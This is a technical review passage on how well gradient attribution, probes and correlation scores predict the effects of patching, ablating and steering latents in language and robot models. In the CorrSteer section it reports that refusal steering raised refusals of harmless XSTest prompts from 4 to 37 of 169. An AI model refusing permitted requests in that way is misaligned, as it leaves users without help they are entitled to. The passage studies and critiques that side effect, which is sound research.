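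Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by running the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and averaging the absolute scores. When the later head's layer is blocked, the component in the example scores 1.0, so its average is above zero. The average is useful for deciding what to patch, but it no longer predicts the size of the effect.

Zhang and Wang compared AtP* with other corrections on Pythia-410M, a small open model, where it lowered the error for attention heads from 4.4 to 2.9 percent. This comparison deserves little weight because they wrote their own version of AtP* without official code, and their description of its layer-blocking step does not match the procedure that Kramár and colleagues proposed. They describe the step as removing gradients where a component's "activation region changes".

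### Estimating the error from curvature

Zhang and Wang's own approach is to estimate how wrong a score is before patching anything. With δ for the change in activation, a Taylor expansion splits the realized effect into three parts:

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ

The first term is the attribution score. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slope changes as the activation moves. Φ is the remainder. If H changes along the path at a rate of at most L, Φ is at most L‖δ‖³/6, so it is negligible for small patches but can dominate for large ones.

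H is too big to write out, but the calculation only needs the product Hδ, which a second backward pass provides. Zhang and Wang add ½ δᵀHδ to the score as a correction. In the sigmoid example, the correction is −0.079, which brings the prediction to −0.098. This is about five times the uncorrected prediction but only about a ninth of the actual change, because Φ accounts for the remaining −0.780.

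They also divide the size of the correction by the size of the original score to get a *reliability score*:

R = |½ δᵀHδ| / |∇M · δ|

An R near zero means curvature hardly matters, while an R of 1 means curvature could double the estimate or cancel it. In the example, R is 4, which correctly marks the prediction as untrustworthy, although the actual error is much larger, at about 44 times the prediction.

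On 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 percent of the scores that were wrong by more than half. In total it flagged 40 percent of all components, and nearly two thirds of those flags were false alarms. This false alarm rate is acceptable if the next step is a check that takes little compute. One success was a GPT-2 head that ranks 7th by patching but 27th by attribution, which had underestimated its effect more than fourfold. Its R was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

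Zhang and Wang found that gradient estimates can't be reliably corrected using only the curvature of the component itself, such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates for neurons with the local value gave errors above 750 percent. Most of the error apparently arises in later layers, as they respond to the patch.

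For large patches, they divide δ into K equal steps and apply the correction at each one, which shrinks the error bound in proportion to 1/K². In the sigmoid example, four steps give −0.949, which is 8 percent too large. The table gives their results for attention heads. Each error is averaged over the five heads with the largest realized effects and given as a percentage of the full range of effects.

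| Model (parameters) | Task | Attribution | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | Indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia (410M) | Indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Pythia (410M) | Factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Indirect object | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Factual recall | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | Indirect object | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
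| Gemma 2 (2B) | Factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | Factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | Factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The error depends heavily on the task, but model size makes no clear difference in this range. The correction nearly removes the error for indirect objects in most models, but for factual recall, corrected attribution is still off by about half in the two largest models. For indirect objects in Pythia, a single step overshoots and doubles the error. Plain attribution is also worst at finding the important heads for factual recall. In Llama, the top five heads by attribution and by patching overlap by 78 percent for indirect objects and 46 percent for factual recall.

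The factual test is somewhat artificial because the corrupted prompt has a random token in one position. Zhang and Wang also tried more natural pairs, such as swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. With these pairs, the one-step correction removed 54 percent of the error on GPT-2 and 59 percent on Pythia.

The error also depends on the type of component. In Pythia-410M, the median error of plain attribution was about 4 percent for heads and 45 percent for the residual stream, the running total that all layers add to. For neurons, it was 35 percent when the patch changed the input to the neuron's activation function but only 4 percent when it changed the output, since the patch then does not pass through that function. Sparse autoencoder latents have their own activation function, which causes extra error that Zhang and Wang leave for later work to measure.

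### Correcting scores with a few exact measurements

A correction is worth using only if it takes less compute than patching. Zhang and Wang's first paper is unreliable on this point because the joint calculation that it claims can supply the corrections for all components, in two backward passes per prompt, includes terms that don't belong in them. The calculation moves all components together, so component i's entry in the product is δᵢ · Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδⱼ, which includes its interactions with every other component. The correction for patching component i alone needs only δᵢHᵢᵢδᵢ.

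In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured the ratio of each attention head's interactions to its own curvature in Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba. The median ratio was 5.8 when they considered 32 heads and 77 when they considered all 1,152.

The October 2026 paper takes a simpler approach. An evaluator who patches a component learns its true effect and the error in its score. On a single prompt, many of these errors have the same sign, so a sample can reveal an offset that most components share. Zhang and colleagues patch 64 neurons in a layer, spread evenly from high-scoring to low-scoring, and add the median error to the score of every unpatched neuron. They then use another 192 patches to replace the highest remaining scores with exact values.

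The sample used to estimate the offset has to be representative. Estimating the offset from the highest-scoring neurons instead increased the overall error in eight of nine settings.

They timed this against the alternatives on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons in each layer. The results for indirect objects are below, with error as a percentage of the total effect of all neurons. The curvature corrections and integrated gradients were applied to 256 neurons, and plain scores were used for the rest.

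| Method | Seconds per layer | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attribution | 0.29 | 1.47 |
| Attribution, then patching the highest scores | 2.61 | 1.29 |
| Attribution with the sampled offset | 2.69 | 0.95 |
| One-step curvature correction | 18.69 | 1.32 |
| Five-step curvature correction | 169.23 | 1.31 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 147.10 | 1.31 |
| Patching every neuron | 125.24 | 0 |

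The five-step correction took longer than patching every neuron in the layer and still left most of the error. In another timing, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact patches. These results weaken the case for the curvature correction in settings like this one, where an exact patch is quick.

Across three tasks on Gemma, the sampled offset reduced the average error by 17 to 26 percent compared with spending the same time on patching the highest scores. But plain attribution was already wrong by less than 2 percent, and both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the offset adds little for an evaluator who just wants a shortlist. These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones for heads, which cover only the five largest effects.

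How much time it saves depends on the accuracy required. To get the error for indirect objects below 1 percent, an evaluator who patched from the top of the list would need 2,416 patches and 16.4 seconds per layer, compared with 2.1 seconds using the offset method. For subject-verb agreement, 32 patches and 0.4 seconds would be enough, which is faster than the offset method. For factual recall, the offset method doesn't get the error below 1 percent.

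Zhang and colleagues also estimated each head's typical error from 50 prompts and used it to correct the head's average effect on new prompts. This cut the error in these averages by 75 to 79 percent on factual recall, but raised it by 52 percent on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. In the Qwen2.5-7B case, the sample was probably biased because they had measured heads mainly on prompts where the scores were high.

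Loading the model, making the measurements and fitting the correction took between 384 and 1,050 seconds in total for each combination of model and task. Where the correction of averages helped, it saved enough time to make up for this after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Using past errors to decide which heads to patch took longer to do so, needing between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts at the smallest budget. For an analysis of 100 prompts, patching the heads with the highest scores was better in every case.

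### One method, two robots

These experiments all use text models and short, controlled tasks. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, checked attribution patching on two models that control robot arms using camera images and written instructions. They altered the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", then copied activations from the original run into the altered one, layer by layer. The metric was how far the model's output departed from a recorded human demonstration.

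The correlation between the attribution scores and the patching effects was 0.946 for Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 model, but 0.089 for Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.49). That p-value implies about 60 pairs of scores and effects. If the pairs were independent, the 95 percent interval for π0.5 would run from roughly −0.16 to 0.33, so a strong correlation is unlikely.

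The worst errors came from instructions about direction. Attribution predicted that these would have the largest positive effect of any alteration, but patching found a negative effect. In four layers, the predicted effects were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the measured effects were between −0.05 and −0.35. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25, which is still weak.

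Wulff and Cangelosi can't explain why the models differ so much. GR00T uses dedicated layers to feed language into the part that generates movements, whereas π0.5 mixes it in through shared attention, but the two differ in other ways too. An evaluator who had validated her scores on GR00T would have had good reason to trust them, but would have got both the size and the sign wrong on π0.5.

### Patching is exact about a narrow question

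The comparisons so far have used patching as the standard for judging attribution scores. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) shows how much that standard depends on the details of the patch. Dhawan used a model of the fruit fly's visual system whose wiring follows the anatomy of the real fly. The model has only 604 classes of connection, so he could intervene on every one, in ten trained versions of the model and for two behaviours that concern how it perceives moving stripes.

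He used three main replacement values. The first was zero. The second was the connection's average signal over other films (a "held-out mean"), and the third was its signal during the other behaviour, which corresponds to activation patching. For each, he computed a gradient attribution designed for that replacement. He then compared scores and effects both when they matched and when they didn't:

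| Score designed for | Actual replacement | Rank correlation, behaviour 1 | Rank correlation, behaviour 2 | True top 20 found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90 | 0.89 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Held-out mean | 0.19 | 0.06 | 9.7 |
| Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.88 | 0.86 | 13.1 |
| Zero | Other behaviour | 0.28 | −0.03 | 9.6 |
| Other behaviour | Other behaviour | 0.81 | 0.76 | 11.4 |

A score designed for one intervention was almost useless for predicting the effects of another. This is because the attribution formula multiplies the slope by the change in activation, which depends on the intervention. Suppose one connection carries a constant signal of 10, and another swings between 2 and −2. Setting both to zero removes a large signal from the first and a small one from the second. Setting each to its average doesn't change the first but still removes the second's signal. The ranking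 of the two connections reverses, even though their slopes stay the same.

The mismatch did much less harm to the search for important connections. The mismatched scores still usually ranked a true top-20 connection above a randomly chosen other one (93 percent of the time with held-out means, compared with 97 percent for matched scores). They identified about 10 of the top 20 out of 604 connection classes. As in the work of Syed and colleagues, scores that estimate effect size poorly can still produce a tolerable shortlist. This is encouraging for evaluators, though a fly's visual system is very different from a language model.

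The exact measurements also disagreed with one another. On average, only five to seven connections were in the top 20 under all three replacements. Repeated runs always produced the same top 20, so noise doesn't explain the disagreement. The three replacements measure different effects, and a connection can matter greatly for one and little for another. An evaluator who plans to disable a latent permanently should test her scores against zero ablation. To learn what distinguishes two similar prompts, she should test the scores against patching between those prompts. For steering at high strength, she would need measurements at that strength.

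The choice of metric can also distort the patching results used as the standard. Dhawan expresses each effect as a fraction of the normal response, and in six of the ten models the second behaviour's normal response was at most about 2 percent of the first's. Dividing by such a small number can make trivial changes look large. The metric also affects how accurate the gradient appears. In one layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an average attribution error of 33 percent when they measured a raw logit and 41 percent when they measured the same token's probability.

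Patching one component at a time also doesn't measure how components work together. In Hanna and colleagues' test on categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"), circuits built from real patching effects were less faithful than the best circuit built from gradients. Dhawan ranked 604 connections by their true individual effects, kept only the top ones, and set the rest to zero. He had to keep a median of 320 before the model behaved normally.

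He could get far smaller circuits by setting the other connections to their average signal during the same film. In 16 of 20 cases, a median of 4.5 connections was then enough. But in 13 of those 16 circuits, no chain of connections led from the eye to the output, so the information about the film must have come from the replacement values.

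## Latents chosen by correlation and what happens when they are changed

Many searches for the latents behind a behaviour use less information about the model's computation than gradient attribution does. Researchers record which latents are active when the behaviour occurs, keep the ones with the highest correlations or probe weights, and then steer or ablate them. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) examined whether the recorded activity reliably predicts the effects of these interventions.

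In one example from Guo and colleagues, Google's Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a 34.9 percent probability of following the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked latents with FDFI, a statistical method that estimates how much each latent helps predict an outcome while allowing for correlations among the latents. Ablating the top-ranked latent raised the probability to 35.3 percent. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 40.3 percent, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Gradient attribution, using a single backward pass, predicted both effects closely. Guo and colleagues chose the example afterwards, by a rule that admitted only cases where gradient attribution had done better, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

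### Identical on every prompt, different under an edit

Suppose an evaluator has two prompts and two latents, A and B. A's activation is 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second, B is inactive on both, and the output metric is 2 on the first and 6 on the second. The model could compute the metric as 2A, 2A + 5B or 2A − 5B, and she can't tell from these data which it is because B is zero on both prompts. But if she steers B up by one unit, the metric doesn't change under the first formula, rises by 5 under the second, and falls by 5 under the third.

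She would hardly choose B, which never fires. The same trouble affects latents that fire often, if they always fire together. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two latents have the same activation X on every prompt, and the output depends only on the second:

H = (X, X), F(H) = x₂

A probe on the first latent, x₁, fits the records perfectly with a slope of 1, so it predicts that raising x₁ by one unit will raise the output by 1. The true effect is 0, because the model doesn't use x₁. This is confounding between components, and collecting more prompts doesn't help as long as the two latents remain perfectly correlated. The records would look the same if the output were x₁, in which case the probe would be right.

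The general result covers any set of prompts. Let V contain every direction that one can build from the differences between observed activations. Take a direction ζ at right angles to V, pick any observed activation x₀, and define a second model:

F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₀)

For every observed prompt, x − x₀ lies in V, so the added term is zero and the two models produce identical records. Their gradients differ by ζ everywhere, however. If α is the first-order effect of an edit in the original model, and ū is the average of that edit over the prompts, the first-order effect in the second model is

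α_ζ = α + ū · ζ

If ū lies even partly outside V, α_ζ can take any real value, depending on the choice of ζ, and the realized effect shifts by the same amount. (For the paired latents, ζ = (1, −1) changes the output from x₂ to x₁.) The data therefore do not determine the effect of the edit, which in statistical terms is not *identified*. The result applies to correlations, differences of means, rank tests, probe weights and FDFI, since each takes the same value for both models.

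Guo and colleagues also found that at least 99.9 percent of the typical steering edit lay outside the range observed in their own data. This is unsurprising because they compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, in groups of at most eleven. Eleven points span at most ten directions, while Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 activations at each token position, so almost any edit would leave the range. More varied prompts would widen the range, but even 1,000 prompts span at most 999 directions, so an evaluator using a realistic number of prompts would usually face the same problem.

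An association score can still happen to match the effect of an edit, but the evaluator can't tell from the records alone whether it does. She can find out from the model itself, because the gradient shows how the output responds in directions that no prompt has covered.

### Why a probe and a gradient disagree

A correlation ranks latents without saying how much the output should change. To get a prediction, Guo and colleagues fit a probe, in this case a straight line that relates the output to a latent's score across prompts. The score measures how far the activations point in the latent's direction. They call the slope of the line β. Multiplying β by the average change that an edit makes to the score gives the probe's prediction, ρ. The gap between this prediction and the first-order effect splits exactly into three terms:

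ρ − α = s + c − e

The term s, the *Stein residual*, comes from curvature across prompts. The probe fits a line through points that may be far apart, while the gradient measures the slope at each point. The term c is the omitted-variable term. A latent's score is correlated with other activations, so the probe attributes their effects to the latent, but editing the latent doesn't change those activations. The last term, e, appears when the size of the edit varies with the model's sensitivity. For example, an ablation removes a lot where a latent is strongly active and nothing where it is inactive, and the output may depend on the latent mainly where it is active.

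Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column below adds the exact change in output, averaged over prompts.

| Term | Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Realized effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = −2 | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| c = 1 | (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e = −0.5 | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

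In the top row, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. In the bottom row, the slope is 1 where the activation is 2 and 0 where the activation is 0. Multiplying the average edit, −1, by the average slope, 0.5, gives −0.5. But only the prompts with a slope of 1 are edited, so multiplying edit by slope for each prompt and then averaging gives −1.

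The probe's prediction in that row is exactly right, and the gradient's is twice the true change. The ablation moves the activation from 2 to 0, and both values occur in the data, so a line through the two observed points gives the true change. The probe is therefore not always wrong when the two predictions differ. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires making the edits.

Sparse autoencoders make the omitted-variable problem worse because they often split one concept among several latents. Guo and colleagues used the variance inflation factor to estimate how well the other latents' directions predict each selected latent's score. The factor is 10 when the other latents account for 90 percent of the variance. It exceeded 10 for at least 96 percent of the selected latents in every model, with medians between 78 and 142. When a concept is split, a ranking can also leave out latents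 that are useful for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that selecting only the highest-scoring latents does not give the best steering. Latents whose directions resemble the probe's tend to steer about as well as the highest-scoring ones.

### How large the gap is in real models

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder on one layer. Their eleven tasks covered facts (such as capitals and birthplaces), antonyms, last letters, patterns within the prompt, and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to measure effects. The outcome was always the log-probability of a fixed answer, measured in standard deviations. They tested no safety behaviours and did not grade any text the models wrote.

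For latents that FDFI had selected, the first-order effect of steering by one unit was typically about 3 to 5 percent of the probe coefficient. They then ablated single latents and compared the realized effects with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from the probe:

| Model | First-order effect as a share of probe coefficient (median, %) | Correct sign, gradient (%) | Correct sign, probe (%) | Correlation with realized effect, gradient | Correlation with realized effect, probe |
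|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6 | 92 | 21 | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2 | 91 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8 | 93 | 17 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 97 | 35 | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's sign agreement of 17 percent looks worse than guessing, but much of this comes from the counting method. The probe uses only the last token position of the prompt, so if a latent fires only at earlier positions, the probe predicts no change, and a prediction of zero counts as a wrong sign. In the 331 combinations of latent and task where both the probe and the gradient predicted a non-negligible ablation effect, their signs agreed in 217, or 66 percent. That is much higher, but still poor for anyone who needs to know whether removing a latent will help or hurt.

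Guo and colleagues also tried probes that average over all token positions, which is closer to what FDFI does. These probes rarely missed a latent altogether. But they still overstated the first-order effect, which was typically 6 to 30 percent of what they predicted, and they got its sign wrong in 16 to 54 percent of cases.

Noise in the probe coefficients doesn't explain the difference in size between the coefficients and the effects. In 20,000 simulations where only noise separated the coefficient from the effect, the median ratio was never as low as the observed one in any model. The evidence on signs is weaker, because noise alone would have produced more disagreements than were observed. Among the 141 FDFI-selected pairs of latent and task where the coefficient and the effect both differed significantly from zero, 27 had opposite signs.

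The gradient predicts the sign of the realized effects well in all four models, but in the two Gemma models its correlation with those effects is only about 0.6. These correlations mix differences between latents with differences between prompts, so they don't directly measure the component-level association an evaluator needs to rank components.

### Larger edits and the choice of latents

A gradient necessarily predicts the effect of a small enough edit correctly. When Guo and colleagues steered by a quarter of a standard deviation of a latent's score, gradient attribution had the right sign for all 380 pairs they tested and explained over 99.9 percent of the variation in effects. But edits of this size typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1 percent, so this agreement mainly confirms that the gradients were computed correctly. The latents tested were those with the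 largest probe coefficients, and these coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times the measured effect.

In a later analysis, which they designed after seeing the main results, they steered by each latent's maximum observed activation and by five times that amount. For the FDFI-selected latents the results were:

| | One maximum activation | Five maximum activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient closer to the measured effect than the probe (% of pairs) | 98–100 | 95–100 |
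| Gradient wrong by more than half (% of pairs) | 4–24 | 65–74 |
| Most probable first answer token changed (% of cases) | 5–22 | 30–68 |

For edits of one maximum activation, the gradient predicted the correct sign of the effect for 95 to 98 percent of pairs, compared with 65 to 83 percent for the probe. At five maximum activations, the gradient still predicted effects better than the probe, but it was badly wrong about the size of most of them. Edits of that strength also change the model's answer most often.

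The measured effect in this table averages over two steering directions, which favours the gradient. Guo and colleagues steered each latent up and down by the same amount, then divided half the difference between the two outputs by the step size. Suppose the output is a + a² and a starts at 0, where the slope is 1. Raising a to 1 raises the output by 2, and lowering it to −1 leaves the output at 0. Half the difference is 1, which matches the slope, although the gradient is wrong about both steps. An evaluator who steers in only one direction could see larger errors than those in the table.

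They also tested how well each score identifies the most influential latent, using the 28 combinations of model and task with at least two FDFI-selected latents. With steps of one standard deviation, gradient attribution ranked the most influential latent first in all 28, compared with 4 for FDFI's statistic and 2 for the probe coefficient. Random choice would be right in about 3. Gradient attribution's count fell to 16 with steps of one maximum activation and to 5 with steps of five maximum activations. At one standard deviation, the median rank correlation between FDFI's statistic and effect size was between 0.03 and 0.20 in the four models. However, all these latents had already passed FDFI's test, and a score usually ranks a preselected group less well than the full set.

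Finally, Guo and colleagues used six rules to select sets of up to ten latents per task, ablated each set as a whole on held-out prompts, and compared the sizes of the average effects. This comparison was also post hoc.

| Rule compared with gradient attribution | Advantage of attribution, in standard deviations (95% interval) | Cases where attribution's set had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.95 (0.29 to 2.15) | 28 of 28 |
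| Rank test | 0.93 (0.28 to 2.12) | 28 of 28 |
| Difference of means | 0.72 (0.06 to 1.80) | 24 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 (0.37 to 2.30) | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 (−0.18 to 1.44) | 23 of 28 |

Ablating the sets of latents with the largest probe coefficients had almost no effect, averaging at most 0.03 standard deviations in any model, while attribution's sets averaged between 0.31 and 2.17. This is partly because many of the latents with large coefficients rarely fire on new prompts, so ablating them removes little. FDFI's sets had larger effects than the probe's, and on Gemma-2-2B they also had larger effects than attribution's.

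The comparison somewhat favored attribution, because its sets were built to have the largest possible combined effect, while the correlation sets were chosen by the absolute value of each latent's correlation. A correlation set could easily include one latent that raises the answer's probability and another that lowers it. Ablating both together would then show little effect, even if each has a large effect on its own. A fairer test would ablate the chosen latents one at a time, or sort them by predicted direction first.

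Adding up the predictions for individual latents can also fail. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the gradients for two sets of ten latents predicted increases of 0.18 and 0.32 standard deviations. Ablating the sets produced decreases of 0.14 and 0.07, although the predictions were nearly right for the two latents that were also ablated individually on this prompt.

### Detecting a word and producing it

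A latent can be strongly associated with a subject simply because it detects that subject in the prompt. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this detection separately from the latent's effect on what the model writes. They first projected each latent's direction onto the model's vocabulary to list the 20 tokens it most favours. A latent's *input score* is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the *output score*, they amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured the probability the model then gave to the highest-ranked token on the list, adjusted for its rank.

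Among 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have high output scores and input scores near zero. One latent in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent for "hair" in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

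An evaluator who names latents by reading the texts that activate them, as most researchers do, could therefore choose the "primary" kind and wrongly conclude that the model can't be steered towards the concept. Discarding latents with low output scores raised the average number of listed tokens in a steered text from about 0.5 to between 1.1 and 1.4. This result is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success both depend on the same list of tokens.

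AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent check. Filtering raised the score of steering with latents from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their results with the lower scores that AxBench's developers had published for latents, so some of the improvement comes from other differences in the set-up. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

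Computing the output score involves a small intervention, but it takes only one forward pass per latent, however many prompts the evaluator has. The score is less suited to safety work because it depends on a fixed list of words. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures, and a latent that makes an assistant's advice less honest might not favour any particular word.

### Correlation first, then a test

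Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, accept that correlation doesn't prove an effect and use it only to find candidates. They run a model on a set of tasks, record each latent's strongest activation while the model writes its answer, and correlate this with whether the answer was good. In every layer but the first, they choose the latent with the highest positive correlation. To steer the model, they add each chosen latent's direction, scaled by the latent's average activation on the good answers.

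CorrSteer has three versions. CorrSteer-S uses only the latent with the highest correlation, and CorrSteer-A uses one from each layer. Only CorrSteer-P tests each latent by intervention. It starts from the same list as CorrSteer-A, steers with each latent alone on a validation set, and keeps only those that improve the results.

The main safety result is on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a model should refuse. Gemma-2-2B refused 46.6 percent of them without steering, and steering with CorrSteer-S's single latent left this rate unchanged. CorrSteer-A, the version without the test, did better on average than CorrSteer-P, raising the rate to 73.8 percent compared with 66.1 percent. CorrSteer-P's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

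The validation set was probably too small. Cho and colleagues used 27 percent of the HarmBench prompts (108) to select latents and 3 percent (12) to validate them, so a single refusal changes a latent's validation result by about eight percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of the 31 candidates passed. Yet steering with only the most strongly correlated latent reduced refusals on the 280 test prompts from two to one, while CorrSteer-A raised them to 17.9 percent and CorrSteer-P to 15.7 percent.

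On BBQ, a test of social bias, both versions had 4,000 samples for selecting latents, and the pruned version, CorrSteer-P, did better. On questions that the text leaves ambiguous, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy was 59.5 percent without steering, 62.1 percent with CorrSteer-A and 66.0 percent with CorrSteer-P. Pruning also reduced side effects. None of the answers that CorrSteer-P changed on these questions went from right to wrong, compared with 9 percent of those that CorrSteer-A changed.

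More refusals are useful only if the model still answers harmless questions. Cho and colleagues varied the steering strength on Gemma-2-2B and also counted refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest, which resemble dangerous requests but aren't:

| Strength relative to CorrSteer's default | Harmful requests refused (%) | Safe prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 9.5 |
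| 1.0 | 60.4 | 21.9 |
| 1.5 | 60.4 | 36.7 |
| 2.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

At the default strength, the model refused 37 of the 169 safe prompts, up from 4. The overall XSTest score stayed at about 87 percent, but it also counts unsafe prompts, where additional refusals are correct and can offset mistaken refusals of safe ones. Cho and colleagues cite this score to conclude that steering doesn't cause excessive refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the increase in refusals of safe prompts. At twice the default strength, the model broke down.

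A high correlation is also weak evidence of a latent's role. In the HarmBench list for Gemma-2-2B, a latent labelled as negative sentiments or refusals has a correlation of 0.71. A latent for food and culinary experiences has a correlation of 0.75, and those for semicolons and for worship both have 0.69. The labels come from automated descriptions and may be wrong, but correlations this similar cannot distinguish latents that produce refusals from those that merely accompany them.

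Latents that were more active on wrong answers proved poor candidates for removal. When Cho and colleagues subtracted these latents' directions in every layer, refusals on HarmBench rose by only three points, and accuracy on BBQ's unambiguous questions fell from 75 to 12 percent. An evaluator who tries to make a model safer by suppressing whatever is active when it misbehaves could do similar damage.

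Amplifying latents chosen by correlation still worked far better than amplifying latents chosen at random. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, steering with random latents reduced accuracy to 28.7 percent, close to guessing, even when the model could only answer with one of the four answer letters. CorrSteer-A reached 55.5 percent without that restriction, slightly above the unsteered model's 52.2 percent.

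These steering successes are compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that ablating their sets of latents had almost no effect. Ablation can only remove activity that is already there, while steering adds a direction whether or not the latent was active. A latent that contributes nothing to a model's ordinary refusals may still produce refusals when amplified, so Cho and colleagues can find a latent that is useful for controlling refusal without finding what normally causes it.

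CorrSteer's intervention test can't recover a latent that the score ranked too low, and patching from the top of a ranked list has the same limitation. CorrSteer takes only one latent from each layer, so it would probably never test a latent like the one FDFI ranked 23rd for "Turkish".

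## Attribution methods that agree with each other but not with interventions

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether an evaluator who has no time for interventions can safely trust the latents on which several attribution methods agree. They applied three methods to the latents of GPT-2 small, then ablated and steered the same latents. The methods agreed with one another far more closely than they agreed with the interventions.

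### Three explanations of one probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes to tell positive from negative sentences in movie reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on the model's seventh layer, and recorded the activations at each sentence's last token. The first probe was linear: it multiplies each latent's activation by a weight and adds up the results. It classified 76 percent of sentences correctly, with only about 1,400 nonzero weights. The second probe was a small neural network trained on the 116 latents that had a nonzero weight in the linear probe and were active in at least 5 percent of sentences. It classified about 74 percent correctly.

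The first attribution method, SHAP, uses *Shapley values*, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Suppose a probe outputs 0 without latents A and B, 2 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 6 with both. If A joins first, A adds 2 and B adds 4. If B joins first, B adds nothing and A adds 6. A latent's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders, which is 4 for A and 2 for B. A probe can't run with a latent missing, so SHAP replaces the missing latent's value with values from background sentences (100 in this study).

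The other two methods multiply a latent's distance from its background average by the probe's slope. One takes the slope at the sentence itself ("gradient times input"), and integrated gradients averages it along the path from the background. For the linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula:

score = w · (x − x̄)

Here w is the latent's weight, x is its activation on the sentence, and x̄ is its average activation over the background. The methods agree perfectly in this case because they are the same calculation. They can differ for the neural network, where the rank correlations between them ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

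All three methods explain the probe, so their results are association scores, and the study says little about attribution patching.

### Importance and direction

The interventions acted on GPT-2 itself. Ablation set a latent to zero, and steering raised it by an amount proportional to its typical activation. The outcome measure was the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" at the end of the sentence.

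Xie and Al-Moubayed scored importance and direction separately. For importance, they correlated the absolute scores with the absolute effects. For direction, they kept the signs. A score can do well on one and badly on the other, as in this invented example:

| Latent | Realized effect | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| C | −2 | 2 | −3 |
| D | −1 | 1 | −4 |
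| **Rank correlation, importance** | | 1 | −1 |
| **Rank correlation, direction** | | −1 | 0.6 |

Method 1 ranks the latents perfectly by importance but gets signs wrong, so using it to make the model more positive would make it more negative. Method 2 gets every sign right but ranks the least important latent first.

The actual results for steering all 116 latents, one at a time and at the last token only, were:

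| Probe | Score | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP and both gradient methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
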